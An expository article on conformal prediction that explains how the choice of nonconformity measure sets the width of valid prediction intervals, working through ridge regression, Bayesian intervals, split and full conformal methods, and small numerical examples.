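# Efficiency of conformal regression: how the nonconformity measure sets the width of prediction intervals, with ridge regression as the example

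## Prediction intervals and ridge regression

Conformal regression is a family of statistical methods that put a margin of error around a numerical prediction. Given any prediction rule and a probability, say 90%, these methods return a range that contains the true value with at least that probability. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the data's distribution and however poor the prediction rule, though a poor rule gives a wide range. Research on *efficiency* examines which choices make the ranges narrow and how close they come to the narrowest possible. Ridge regression, a linear method with a single tuning parameter, is a good test case because it is simple enough to work through in full and its conformal intervals can be compared with Bayesian ones.

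### Intervals, coverage and exchangeable data

Suppose a phone predicts that the drive to work will take 40 minutes. This point prediction doesn't show how far off it may be. A *prediction interval* gives a range, such as 32 to 48 minutes, that should contain the actual time on nine mornings in ten. The nine in ten is the *confidence level*, written 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted error rate (here 0.1). The interval's *coverage* is the probability that it contains the true value, and a method is *valid* if its coverage is at least 1 − ε.

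That probability depends on what one averages over. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define *marginal coverage* as P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε, where C(x) is the interval for the input x and the probability is taken over both the past mornings used for the prediction and the morning being predicted. A marginal guarantee can hide poor coverage under particular conditions. If one morning in five is rainy, intervals that contain the true value on 97.5% of dry mornings and 60% of wet ones have 90% coverage overall.

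*Conditional coverage* is how often the interval is right when something is held fixed. If the training set is fixed, it is how often the interval will be right on future mornings, given the phone's record of past mornings. For independent draws, this is usually close to the marginal coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate it for split conformal prediction, which fits the prediction rule on one part of the data and measures its errors on another part, the calibration set. With 99 calibration points and a 90% level, coverage varies between calibration sets, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

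Coverage conditional on the input is much harder to guarantee. If the input is just "wet" or "dry", a separate interval for each group is enough, given enough mornings of both kinds. If the input varies continuously, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that guarantees coverage at every input value for every distribution must return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − ε, even when the data are well behaved. This is because the training data will almost surely not contain the exact value x, so they cannot rule out an extreme label there. Guarantees that hold for every distribution are therefore either marginal or conditional on something coarser than the exact input.

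They also need the data to be *exchangeable*, which means that reordering the observations does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although they are not independent, since each card dealt changes the odds for the next. Commuting times are not exchangeable if roadworks start halfway through the record, because the later mornings differ systematically from the earlier ones.

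### The ridge estimator

Each observation consists of an input xᵢ, a vector of d numbers, and a label yᵢ. A linear rule predicts the label as w·x for some vector of coefficients w. Least squares picks the w with the smallest sum of squared errors on the n training observations. Ridge regression adds a charge for large coefficients:

minimise Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + a‖w‖², with a > 0.

Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector Y, after subtracting their means so that no intercept is needed. The objective expands to Y'Y − 2w'X'Y + w'(X'X + aI)w, where the prime marks a transpose and I is the identity matrix. Its derivative in w is 2(X'X + aI)w − 2X'Y, and setting this to zero gives

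ŵ = (X'X + aI)⁻¹X'Y, with the prediction ŷ = x'ŵ at a test input x.

*Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) credits ridge regression to Hoerl and Kennard in 1970 and explains the problem it solves. When some inputs nearly duplicate others, X'X has eigenvalues close to zero, and inverting it produces very large, unstable coefficients. Ridge regression adds a to the diagonal of X'X, which raises every eigenvalue by a.

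With one input variable, the ridge formula reduces to ŵ = Σxᵢyᵢ/(Σxᵢ² + a). If Σxᵢ² = 100 and the least-squares slope is 2, a penalty of a = 25 lowers the slope to 200/125 = 1.6. Least squares would give the same slope after adding one artificial observation at x = 5 with label 0. Hastie shows that, in general, ridge regression is least squares with d extra observations, one at distance √a along each axis, all labelled zero.

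With several variables the shrinkage is uneven. Consider the principal directions of the training inputs, and let s² be the sum of squares of the inputs along one of them. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient along that direction by s²/(s² + a). Directions in which the inputs vary a great deal hardly notice the penalty, while directions in which they vary little lose most of their coefficient. Hastie's formulas for bias and variance then give the mean squared error of the coefficient along each direction as (σ²s² + a²β²)/(s² + a)², where σ² is the noise variance and β the true coefficient. With σ² = 1 and β = 1:

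| Penalty a | Share kept, s² = 100 | Squared error, s² = 100 | Share kept, s² = 1 | Squared error, s² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.046 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

The table shows the effects of setting the penalty too low and too high. With no penalty, the coefficient in the weak direction is correct on average but varies widely from sample to sample because the regression is fitting noise. This overfitting gets worse as d approaches n. Once d exceeds n, an unpenalised fit can match every training point exactly, so the training errors don't indicate how large the errors on new data will be. With a penalty of 25, the variance almost disappears, but so does the effect the regression was meant to find, and even in the well-measured direction the error is more than four times as large as under least squares.

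*High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) restates Hoerl and Kennard's theorem that there is always a positive penalty at which the ridge estimator has a smaller mean squared error than the unpenalised one. The theorem does not specify the penalty, since the best value depends on the unknown coefficients. According to Hastie, the gains are largest when d/n is large or the signal is weak. In his simulation, with 100 observations, 54 variables and a signal that accounts for 77% of the variance, the least-squares coefficients are "wild but unbiased", and a well-chosen penalty brings them much closer to the true values. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, finds a reasonable penalty from the data alone.

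The effect of a given a depends on n, because X'X grows with every observation and a does not. It is therefore often more convenient to work with the penalty per observation, λ = a/n. *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models* (2012) uses this notation and writes the estimator as (X'X/n + λI)⁻¹X'Y/n. (Hastie uses λ for the total penalty a.) If a is fixed, its effect disappears as data accumulate, whereas a fixed λ keeps shrinking the coefficients by the same proportion. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) notes that if the penalty is negligible relative to n, the standard large-sample approximation misses the trade-off between bias and variance present in any real sample.

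### The Bayesian reading and its interval

The penalty looks like an arbitrary device, but it has an exact probabilistic meaning. Suppose the labels follow yᵢ = w·xᵢ + ξᵢ, where the noise terms ξᵢ are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². Suppose also that the coefficients are themselves random, and that before seeing any data one believes each to be Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of w given the data is proportional to

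exp(−[Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖²] / 2σ²).

The expression in brackets is the ridge objective with a = σ²/τ², the ratio of noise variance to prior variance. So a should be large when the labels are noisy or the prior strongly favors small coefficients. In the table above, σ² was 1 and the coefficients had size 1, which is why a = 1 did better than both smaller and larger values.

Completing the square in w shows that the whole distribution of w given the data is Gaussian, with mean ŵ and covariance σ²(X'X + aI)⁻¹. For a test input x, the uncertainty about w contributes a variance of σ²g to the prediction, where

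g = x'(X'X + aI)⁻¹x

is the *leverage term*. The new label carries its own noise on top, with variance σ². So the label is Gaussian with mean ŷ and variance σ²(1 + g), and the interval at level 1 − ε is

ŷ ± zσ√(1 + g),

where z is the 1 − ε/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for a 90% interval and 1.96 for 95%.

The 1 under the root comes from noise, which more data cannot remove. The g comes from uncertainty about the coefficients, and it is large when x lies far from the training inputs. For a test input typical of the training data and a small penalty, g is roughly d/n, so with five variables and 100 observations it widens the interval by only about 2.5%. In the one-variable example with Σxᵢ² = 100 and no penalty, a test input at x = 10 has g = 1, which makes the interval 41% wider than noise alone would.

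Burnaev and Vovk (2018) note in *Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression* that, if the model is right, this interval has exactly the stated coverage conditionally on both the training set and the test input, and is the shortest interval with this property. This does not contradict the impossibility result for conditional coverage, because the guarantee no longer covers every distribution. It requires the true relation to be linear, the noise to be Gaussian and independent with the same variance at every input, σ to be known, and the coefficients to come from the assumed prior with the right a. The inputs may have any distribution. Setting a = 0 gives the textbook least-squares interval, which does not need the prior but loses the conditional guarantee.

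The prior matters more than one would expect from the formula for the width. In *The typicalness framework*, Melluish, Saunders and colleagues (2001) drew five coefficients from a standard Gaussian, drew inputs uniformly between −10 and 10 in each of five dimensions, and added Gaussian noise of variance 1. They used 100 training and 100 test points and repeated the experiment ten times. With a = 1, the correct value, the Bayesian intervals had the correct coverage. With a = 10,000, only about 15% of the labels fell inside the 90% intervals.

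The sum of squares of the inputs is about 3,300 along each direction, so a penalty of 10,000 shrinks each coefficient to a quarter of its size. Predictions then miss by about 10 units, while the 90% interval extends less than 2 units on either side. The output doesn't reveal this error, because the penalty affects the width only through g, which was small to begin with, and the intervals for the two penalties were almost equally wide.

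The Bayesian intervals also had the wrong width on two standard real datasets, for which Melluish and colleagues chose a to give a reasonable squared error. The intervals were too narrow for the fuel consumption of cars and needlessly wide for house prices in Boston. Melluish and colleagues fixed σ at 1 in their version of the formula, which may be part of the explanation.

### Validity and width

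Validity and width therefore have to be assessed separately, and widths are worth comparing only between valid methods. The intervals with a = 10,000 were narrow but nearly always wrong. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity is valid, since it always contains the true value, but it is useless.

Even then the comparison depends on the confidence level. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, describe a trade-off between accuracy and reliability, and recommend looking at the intervals for several levels together, each nested inside those for higher levels. For the Bayesian ridge interval, going from 80% to 99% confidence doubles the width. For other methods the increase can be quite different.

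Gammerman and Vovk propose a construction that is valid for any exchangeable data, so that efficiency becomes "the only thing we need to worry about". The construction uses a rule called a nonconformity measure to score how badly each observation fits with the rest, and keeps the candidate labels for which the new observation does not fit too badly.

Conformal prediction grew out of work at Royal Holloway, University of London. In *Learning by Transduction* (1998), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik attached a measure of confidence to individual classifications by support vector machines and tried it on handwritten 2s and 7s. A year later, Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk gave the method its present form, based on p-values. *Ridge Regression Confidence Machine* (Nouretdinov, Melluish and Vovk, 2001) extended it to ridge regression, where the label can be any real number, so trying every candidate one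 by one is impossible. Papadopoulos and colleagues added the split version in 2002, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published the first book on the subject, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, in 2005.

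## Nonconformity measures and why every one of them gives valid intervals

Conformal prediction tests each possible label in turn. To decide whether 55 minutes belongs in the interval for tomorrow's drive, it adds 55 to the record of past mornings as if that were tomorrow's true time. If the new entry ranks among the oddest few per cent of the enlarged record, by a measure of oddness that the user chooses, 55 is left out of the interval. Otherwise it is kept.

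### Scores, p-values and prediction sets

Gammerman and Vovk define a *nonconformity measure* as a function that turns any sequence of observations into a sequence of numbers, the *nonconformity scores*, one for each observation. A high score means that the observation fits badly with the rest of the data. The only condition, called *symmetry*, is that swapping two observations swaps their scores and leaves all the other scores unchanged. A score can therefore depend on the observation itself and on the other observations, but not on the order in which they appear.

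The usual nonconformity measure for regression is the absolute residual, Sᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|, where ŷᵢ is the prediction for observation i from a rule fitted to all the observations. With ridge regression this score is symmetric, because X'X and X'Y are sums over the observations and don't depend on their order. The score is not symmetric if the rule gives recent observations more weight.

Now take n training observations, a test input xₙ₊₁ and a candidate label y. Add (xₙ₊₁, y) to the data and compute all n + 1 scores from the enlarged dataset. The *conformal p-value* of the candidate is

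p(y) = (number of i from 1 to n + 1 with Sᵢ ≥ Sₙ₊₁) / (n + 1).

This is the share of observations that fit no better than the candidate does. The test point counts itself, so p(y) lies between 1/(n + 1) and 1. The prediction set at level 1 − ε contains every candidate that passes the test:

C(xₙ₊₁) = {y : p(y) > ε}.

A smaller ε lets more candidates in, so the sets for different levels are nested.

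Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, work through an example with no inputs. In 1900 the students of Emanuel Czuber drew balls from an urn, 100 draws at a time, and counted how often one particular ball of the six came up. Their first 19 counts range from 10 to 22 and add up to 314. To predict the next count, we add a candidate value to these 19 and score each of the twenty numbers by its distance from their average. A candidate of 23 makes the average 16.85 and lies 6.15 away from it. Only the count of 10 lies farther away, so p(23) = 2/20 = 0.10. A candidate of 24 lies farther from the average than any of the 19 counts, so p(24) = 1/20 = 0.05, and 24 is excluded at ε = 0.05. The 95% set contains the whole numbers from 10 to 23, and the actual count was 16.

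Fisher's classical interval, which assumes a normal distribution, runs from 9.55 to 23.51 and contains the same whole numbers as the conformal interval. Czuber's counts are close to normal, and dropping Fisher's assumption did not widen the interval here.

### The coverage theorem

If the n + 1 observations are exchangeable and the nonconformity measure is symmetric, then C(xₙ₊₁) contains the true label yₙ₊₁ with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for every ε, every n and every distribution of the data.

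1. **Only the true label matters.** The set misses the true label exactly when p(yₙ₊₁) ≤ ε. So the proof needs only the scores S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁ of the n + 1 real observations. The scores that arise from wrong candidates affect the width of the set and have no effect on coverage.
2. **The scores are exchangeable.** Reordering the observations does not change their joint distribution (exchangeability of the data). Reordering the observations also reorders the scores in the same way and changes nothing else about them (symmetry of the measure). So reordering the scores does not change their joint distribution either.
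3. **Few scores can be extreme.** Take any list of n + 1 numbers, and call an entry extreme if at most ε(n + 1) entries, itself included, are at least as large as it is. Every extreme entry is at least as large as the smallest extreme entry, so there are at most ε(n + 1) of them. This is arithmetic and uses neither premise.
4. **The test point has no special chance of being extreme.** By step 2, each of the n + 1 positions has the same probability of holding an extreme score. These probabilities add up to the expected number of extreme scores, which is at most ε(n + 1), so each is at most ε. The test score is extreme exactly when p(yₙ₊₁) ≤ ε, so the set misses the true label with probability at most ε.

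Nothing in the argument requires the model to be any good, or n to be large.

If no scores tie, coverage can't be far above the target either. Exactly ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋ of the scores are then extreme, so coverage is ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1). Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) proved the resulting upper bound of 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1) in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. With 100 observations and a 90% level, coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%.

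Ties raise coverage, because tied observations all count towards p(y). Shafer and Vovk drew 1,000 samples of 25 iris flowers and predicted the species of the last flower in each from the length of its sepals, at the 92% level. A measure based on the distance to the species average rarely produced ties, and its prediction sets contained the true species 918 times. Two measures with many tied scores, one based on nearest neighbours and one on a support vector machine, gave sets that did so 959 and 957 times. But these two measures narrowed the answer to a single species in only 196 and 237 samples, compared with 474 for the species average.

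Breaking ties at random makes the coverage exact. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and define the *smoothed* p-value as

p(y) = (number of i with Sᵢ > Sₙ₊₁ + u × number of i with Sᵢ = Sₙ₊₁) / (n + 1).

Suppose m scores share some value and j scores are larger. The test score is one of the m with probability m/(n + 1), and in that case the smoothed p-value is uniform between j/(n + 1) and (j + m)/(n + 1). Across all the distinct values, these ranges cover 0 to 1 without overlapping, and each has probability equal to its length. The p-value of the true label is therefore uniform, and it is at most ε with probability exactly ε. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, call this exact validity and call the unsmoothed version conservatively valid. The drawback of smoothing is that two people with the same data and the same measure can get different sets. With continuous scores,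 the two versions differ by at most 1/(n + 1) in coverage, and most users don't smooth.

### Full and split conformal prediction

The definition translates directly into a procedure, *full conformal prediction*:

1. Choose a nonconformity measure and an error rate ε.
2. Pick a candidate label y and add (xₙ₊₁, y) to the n training observations.
3. Refit the model to all n + 1 observations and compute their scores.
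4. Compute p(y), and keep y if p(y) > ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every possible label.

When the label is a real number, step 5 never ends because there are infinitely many values to try. Hong and Nasreddine (2026) point out in *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* that the theorem's guarantee applies to the exact set, not to one approximated by trying a grid of values. They also warn that the exact set can consist of several separate intervals. For ridge regression, a short calculation finds the exact set without a grid.

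*Split conformal prediction* needs only one fit. With absolute residuals as scores, it works as follows, where n now counts the calibration points alone:

1. Divide the data into a training part and a calibration set of n observations.
2. Fit the prediction rule to the training part.
3. Compute the absolute residual |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| of each calibration point.
4. Let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, and let q be the k-th smallest of these residuals.
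5. For a test input with prediction ŷ, return the interval ŷ ± q.

The value of k follows from the p-value. A candidate y has the score |y − ŷ|, and the fitted rule does not depend on y. The candidate stays in the set if its p-value is above ε, which means that the number of calibration residuals at least as large as |y − ŷ|, plus one for the test point, exceeds ε(n + 1). Equivalently, fewer than (n + 1)(1 − ε) residuals are smaller than |y − ŷ|. Since the number of residuals is an integer, this means that fewer than k of them are smaller than |y − ŷ|, which is true exactly when |y − ŷ| ≤ q.

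Suppose the phone has 19 calibration mornings and the confidence level is 90%. Then k = 18, and if the second-largest error was 8 minutes, the interval for a predicted drive of 40 minutes is 32 to 48 minutes. The interval ŷ ± q contains at least 18 of the 19 calibration labels, or 95% of them, although the guarantee for a new morning is only 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues interpret the higher share as a correction for noise. The narrowest interval with 90% coverage on the calibration set would be slightly too optimistic, so the required share is (1 − ε)(1 + 1/n).

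Split conformal prediction is a special case of full conformal prediction. Once the training part is fixed, the score of a point depends on that point alone, so symmetry holds. The calibration points and the test point still have to be exchangeable, but the training part can come from a different source. The phone could fit its rule to last year's traffic and calibrate on this month's. An outdated rule makes larger errors, which widens the intervals, but they remain valid if this month's mornings and tomorrow's are exchangeable.

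Split conformal prediction has the drawback that it uses each data point either to fit the rule or to measure its errors, but not both. The interval also depends on how the data happened to be divided. Lei and colleagues considered reducing this dependence by dividing the data N times, building an interval at level 1 − ε/N from each split, and taking the intersection. The intersection is valid, but they prove that, if the fitting method is stable enough, it is wider than the interval from one split with probability tending to 1. They recommend a single split.

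### Bad measures

The theorem allows any symmetric measure, so it should survive some silly ones.

If every observation gets the same score, say 7, then every candidate y ties with all the data, so p(y) = 1 for every y and the prediction set is the whole line. The smoothed version is no more helpful, since its p-value equals u for every candidate. It returns the whole line with probability 1 − ε and the empty set with probability ε, so its coverage is exactly 1 − ε.

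A score that ignores the label, such as the distance of xᵢ from the average input, does something similar without the random number. The p-value is the same for every candidate label, so the set is the whole line if the test input is ordinary and empty if it is among the most unusual. Using minus the absolute residual as the score ranks the best-fitting points as the oddest. In split form with 99 calibration points and a 90% level, the set then contains every label except those closer to the prediction than the tenth-smallest absolute residual. The excluded labels are the ones one would most like to keep, but the set still contains the true label 90% of the time.

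Less extreme failures only make the intervals too wide. If the phone predicts 0 minutes for every drive, each residual is the driving time, and the interval might run from −52 to 52 minutes. Gammerman and Vovk ran full conformal prediction with ridge residuals in the simulation by Melluish and colleagues. The conformal intervals kept their coverage but became wider with the penalty of 10,000 that had ruined the coverage of the Bayesian intervals.

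The p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so applying the same increasing function to every score leaves the prediction set unchanged. Squared residuals and the logarithms of absolute residuals therefore give the same intervals as absolute residuals. In the example of Czuber's counts, measuring each number's distance from the average of the other 19 instead of all 20 multiplies every score by 20/19, so the interval stays the same. Dividing each residual by a quantity that varies from observation to observation can change the order of the scores, and therefore the intervals.

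Shafer and Vovk also prove that conformal prediction can do at least as well as any prediction method whose sets ignore the order of the data, are nested, and have coverage of at least 1 − ε under every exchangeable distribution. The nonconformity score of an observation is the highest confidence level at which the method would exclude it, given all the others. Conformal sets built from this score are never larger than the method's own sets. A valid method can exclude at most ε(n + 1) of any n + 1 observations when each takes a turn as the test point, because otherwise its coverage would fall below 1 − ε on those same observations in random order. So if the method excludes a candidate, the candidate's score is among the ε(n + 1) highest, and the conformal set excludes it too. Anyone looking for narrow intervals that are valid under exchangeability alone can therefore restrict the search to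 nonconformity measures, unless they want to exploit the order of the data.

### How many observations a finite interval needs

The count in p(y) includes the test point itself, so p(y) is never below 1/(n + 1). If ε is smaller than that, the prediction set is the whole real line, whatever the nonconformity measure. A finite interval therefore needs n ≥ 1/ε − 1. The same limit applies to the split version, where the interval is infinite if k > n. For example, with 98 calibration points and a 99% level, k is 99, but there are only 98 residuals.

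| Confidence level | Fewest calibration points | k with 99 points | k with 999 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 80 | 800 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 900 |
| 95% | 19 | 95 | 950 |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 990 |
| 99.9% | 999 | none | 999 |

For full conformal prediction, the limit applies to the size of the whole training set. Any valid, nested method that ignores the order of the observations is also subject to it. Shafer and Vovk showed that the sets of such a method contain a conformal set, and below the limit every conformal set is the whole line. Bayesian ridge regression gives a finite 99.9% interval from ten observations only because the Gaussian assumption determines the tail, which the data do not show.

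The minimum number of calibration points gives a finite interval, but not a stable one. With 99 points, the width of the 99% interval depends entirely on the largest residual, so one outlier can double it. With 999 points, the width depends on the 990th smallest residual, and making the nine larger ones even larger would not change it.

### When a premise fails

Without exchangeability, the test point can be more likely than the others to have an extreme score, and step 4 of the proof fails. Suppose the phone's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, so that its 90% interval is about ŷ ± 8.2. If roadworks then add 10 minutes to every drive, the interval contains the true time on only 36% of mornings until the calibration set includes drives made during the roadworks.

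Departures from exchangeability in real data are often milder. Shafer and Vovk applied a 95% nearest-neighbour conformal predictor to 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, predicting each digit from those before it. The last 2,007 digits, the usual test set, differ systematically from the first 7,291. In the original order, the error rate was 5% on the first part and 8% on the second. After a random shuffle, which makes the order exchangeable, it was 5% on both.

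Symmetry fails most often when the model is fitted to the training data and the 90% quantile of the residuals on that same data is used as the margin for a new point. The model was fitted to the training labels but not to the test label, so the test residual tends to be larger than the others. Swapping the test point with a training point would change the model and hence every score, which violates symmetry. Lei and colleagues warn that such intervals "can grossly undercover". If an unpenalised fit matches every training point, the interval shrinks to a single number that is almost surely wrong. A ridge penalty reduces the undercoverage by an amount that depends on the size of the penalty.

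Full conformal prediction avoids the mistake by fitting the model to the test point along with all the others, and split conformal prediction avoids it by scoring only points left out of the fit. The jackknife, a compromise between the two, computes each training residual from a model fitted to the other n − 1 observations, and puts the quantile of these residuals around the prediction of a model fitted to all n. This removes the overfitting but not the asymmetry, because each training point still influences the models that score the others, while the test point influences none of them. According to Lei and colleagues, the jackknife has no coverage guarantee in finite samples, and even in large samples a guarantee requires conditions on the fitting method.

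Some fitting algorithms break symmetry because they process the data in sequence. Shafer and Vovk mention implementations of support vector machines that do this. Shuffling the observations first fixes the problem. The guarantee also fails if someone tries several measures on the test point and reports the narrowest interval, because the choice of measure then depends on the widths.

### What the guarantee averages over

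The theorem guarantees only marginal coverage, so coverage can vary widely across inputs. The score that ignores the label gives 100% coverage at ordinary inputs and 0% at unusual ones, yet it satisfies the theorem.

For the same reason, 1 − ε is the probability, before the data arrive, that the procedure will produce a set containing the true value. Once the set is known, the probability that it contains the true value may be different. For example, an empty set never contains it, and the whole real line always does.

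Gammerman and Vovk concede that the guarantee, read literally, is artificial because it assumes a fresh training set for every prediction. They therefore consider predicting observations one at a time, learning each true label before making the next prediction. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, a smoothed conformal predictor makes an error with probability exactly ε at each step, independently of its other errors, even though successive predictions share almost all their data. A phone that updates its record every day would then be wrong on about one morning in ten in the long run, though most of its errors could fall on wet mornings.

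## Computing conformal intervals from ridge regression

Full conformal prediction cannot try every real number as a candidate label, and trying a finite grid of values is slow and inexact. Lei and colleagues write the algorithm with a loop over trial values for each test input, so 1,000 test inputs and 500 trial values require 500,000 fits. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers, as an exercise, to find a distribution and a score for which the set computed on a grid never contains the true label, however fine the grid.

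Gammerman and Vovk describe how residuals may depend on the candidate label in a simple enough way to solve for the whole prediction set at once. In ridge regression, every residual is a linear function of the candidate label, so ridge regression needs neither the loop nor the grid.

### Residuals as straight lines

Fix the penalty a in advance and write M = X'X + aI, where X holds the n training inputs. Then ŵ = M⁻¹X'Y, and the leverage term of the test input x is g = x'M⁻¹x. Adding x with a candidate label y to the data changes the equation for the coefficients from Mw = X'Y to

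(M + xx')w = X'Y + xy.

Its solution is

w = ŵ + uM⁻¹x, where u = (y − ŷ)/(1 + g).

Multiplying this by M + xx' confirms it. The result is X'Y + x(ŷ + u + gu), which equals X'Y + xy because (1 + g)u = y − ŷ. So the candidate label moves the coefficients only along the fixed direction M⁻¹x, by an amount proportional to y − ŷ.

Let rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ'ŵ be the residual of training observation i in the original fit, and let gᵢ = xᵢ'M⁻¹x. After the refit,

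- the residual of training observation i is rᵢ − gᵢu,
- the residual of the test point is u.

The test point pulls the fit towards itself, more strongly when its leverage is larger, so its residual is smaller than y − ŷ.

Since u is linear in y, the vector of all n + 1 residuals has the form A + By. For a training observation, Aᵢ = rᵢ + gᵢŷ/(1 + g) and Bᵢ = −gᵢ/(1 + g). For the test point, Aₙ₊₁ = −ŷ/(1 + g) and Bₙ₊₁ = 1/(1 + g). *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (Tailor, Correia and colleagues, 2025) gives these coefficients, which follow from the Sherman–Morrison formula for updating a matrix inverse when xx' is added to the matrix. The p-value depends only on how the test point's score ranks among the others, so it can change only at values of y where the test residual and a training residual have the same absolute value.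 There are finitely many such values, and one fit is enough to find them all.

If the model needs an intercept, it should enter as an extra input equal to 1 for every observation. Subtracting the mean of the training labels, as is common in an ordinary fit, would treat the test point differently from the training points and break the symmetry that the coverage proof requires.

### The ridge regression confidence machine

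The *ridge regression confidence machine* of Nouretdinov and colleagues uses absolute residuals as scores. Training observation i then counts towards p(y) when |rᵢ − gᵢu| ≥ |u|. The set of values of u for which this holds depends on the size of gᵢ:

- If |gᵢ| < 1, it is the interval between −rᵢ/(1 − gᵢ) and rᵢ/(1 + gᵢ), which shrinks to a single point if rᵢ = 0.
- If |gᵢ| = 1, it is a ray, or the whole line if rᵢ = 0.
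- If |gᵢ| > 1, it is the whole line except for a gap between the same two numbers.

The last two cases arise only when the test input lies far from the training inputs. To find the prediction set:

1. Fit ridge regression once to the training data, and compute ŷ, g and all the rᵢ and gᵢ.
2. Compute the end points for each training observation and convert them to labels with y = ŷ + (1 + g)u.
3. Sort the end points, of which there are at most 2n.
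4. Go through them from left to right, keeping a running total of the observations that count towards p(y). The total is constant between neighbouring end points.
5. Keep every stretch, and every end point, where (total + 1)/(n + 1) > ε.

Burnaev and Nazarov (2016), in *Conformalized Kernel Ridge Regression*, state that computing the interval takes O(n log n) time and O(n) memory once the coefficients are known. Sorting takes most of the time, since the other steps are linear in n.

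In a small example with one input variable and no intercept, the four training points are x = −2, −1, 1, 2 with labels y = −5, −1, 1, 5. Without a penalty, the slope is 22/10 = 2.2. At the test input x = 1, the prediction is 2.2 and g is 0.1. The two outer training points count towards p(y) when y lies between 1.375 and 2.75, and the two inner ones when it lies between 1 and 3.67. So p(y) is 1 on the shorter interval, 0.6 on the rest of the longer one, and 0.2 everywhere else. The 60% prediction set is [1, 3.67]. The 80% set is the same, because p(y) never takes a value between 0.2 and 0.6.

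When the test input is x = 6, three times as far out as any training point, the prediction is 13.2 and g rises to 3.6. The outer training points have gᵢ = ±1.2, so each counts toward p(y) everywhere except in a gap. As a result, p(y) is at least 0.6 for every y, and the 60% set is the whole line. The 40% set consists of the interval from 9.75 to 14.45 and the single label 27. If y is 27, the refitted slope is 4 and all five residuals have size 3, so p(27) = 1. Just above or below 27, p(y) drops back to 0.6.

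Such holes were already known in 2001. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), a paper on a conformal prediction package, reports that the original paper suggested filling them by returning the *convex hull*, the shortest interval that contains the whole set. This only adds labels, so coverage cannot fall, but the interval can become much wider. In the example, the hull runs from 9.75 to 27, a width of 17.25, compared with 4.70 for the set itself. Burnaev and Nazarov measure the width of the hull in their experiments.

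### Ranking signed residuals

Burnaev and Vovk use a slightly different score that gives an explicit formula for the end points. They run conformal prediction twice at error rate ε/2. The *upper* version uses the signed residual, label minus prediction, as the nonconformity score, so it excludes only labels that are too high. The *lower* version reverses the sign and excludes only labels that are too low. Each version misses the true label with probability at most ε/2, so the labels that both versions keep form a valid set at level 1 − ε.

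In the upper version, training observation i counts towards the p-value when rᵢ − gᵢu ≥ u. If 1 + gᵢ is positive, this is the same as u ≤ rᵢ/(1 + gᵢ), or, in terms of the label, y ≤ tᵢ with

tᵢ = ŷ + rᵢ(1 + g)/(1 + gᵢ).

In the lower version, the same observation counts when y ≥ tᵢ, so each training observation contributes one threshold, tᵢ, for both ends of the interval. With the thresholds sorted in increasing order, the upper end is the one with rank ⌈(1 − ε/2)(n + 1)⌉ and the lower end is the one with rank ⌊(ε/2)(n + 1)⌋. The prediction set has no holes because all the rays in the upper version point the same way.

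This requires 1 + gᵢ > 0 for every training observation. Burnaev and Vovk prove that it holds if, in every direction, the squared component of the test input is less than the sum of the squared components of the training inputs plus a. A penalty therefore makes this condition easier to meet. For independent inputs whose second-moment matrix exists and is invertible, the condition holds for all large enough n with probability 1. Without a penalty, it guarantees thresholds in the four-point example for test inputs up to 3.16 in size, although they exist up to 5.

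When 1 + gᵢ is zero or negative, the algorithm from the book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer sets the observation's threshold to minus infinity for the lower end of the interval and plus infinity for the upper end. This can only widen the interval. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström, 2024) restates the algorithm.

The signed version needs more data to give a finite interval. The rank k is at most n only if n ≥ 2/ε − 1, which is 19 observations at 90% and 39 at 95%, about twice the minimum of 1/ε − 1. With four training points, its intervals are finite only up to the 60% level, while the version with absolute residuals also gave a finite interval at 80%, [1, 3.67].

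### The four points at four penalties

At the 60% level with four training points, k is 4 and the lower rank is 1, so the interval runs from the smallest threshold to the largest. For the test input x = 1, the leverage term is 1/(10 + a), and gᵢ is xᵢ/(10 + a).

| Penalty a | Prediction ŷ | Training residuals | Thresholds | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | −0.60, 1.20, −1.20, 0.60 | 1.38, 3.67, 1.00, 2.75 | [1.00, 3.67] | 2.67 |
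| 1 | 2.00 | −1.00, 1.00, −1.00, 1.00 | 0.67, 3.20, 1.00, 2.92 | [0.67, 3.20] | 2.53 |
| 10 | 1.10 | −2.80, 0.10, −0.10, 2.80 | −2.17, 1.21, 1.00, 3.77 | [−2.17, 3.77] | 5.94 |
| a → ∞ | 0 | −5.00, −1.00, 1.00, 5.00 | −5.00, −1.00, 1.00, 5.00 | [−5.00, 5.00] | 10.00 |

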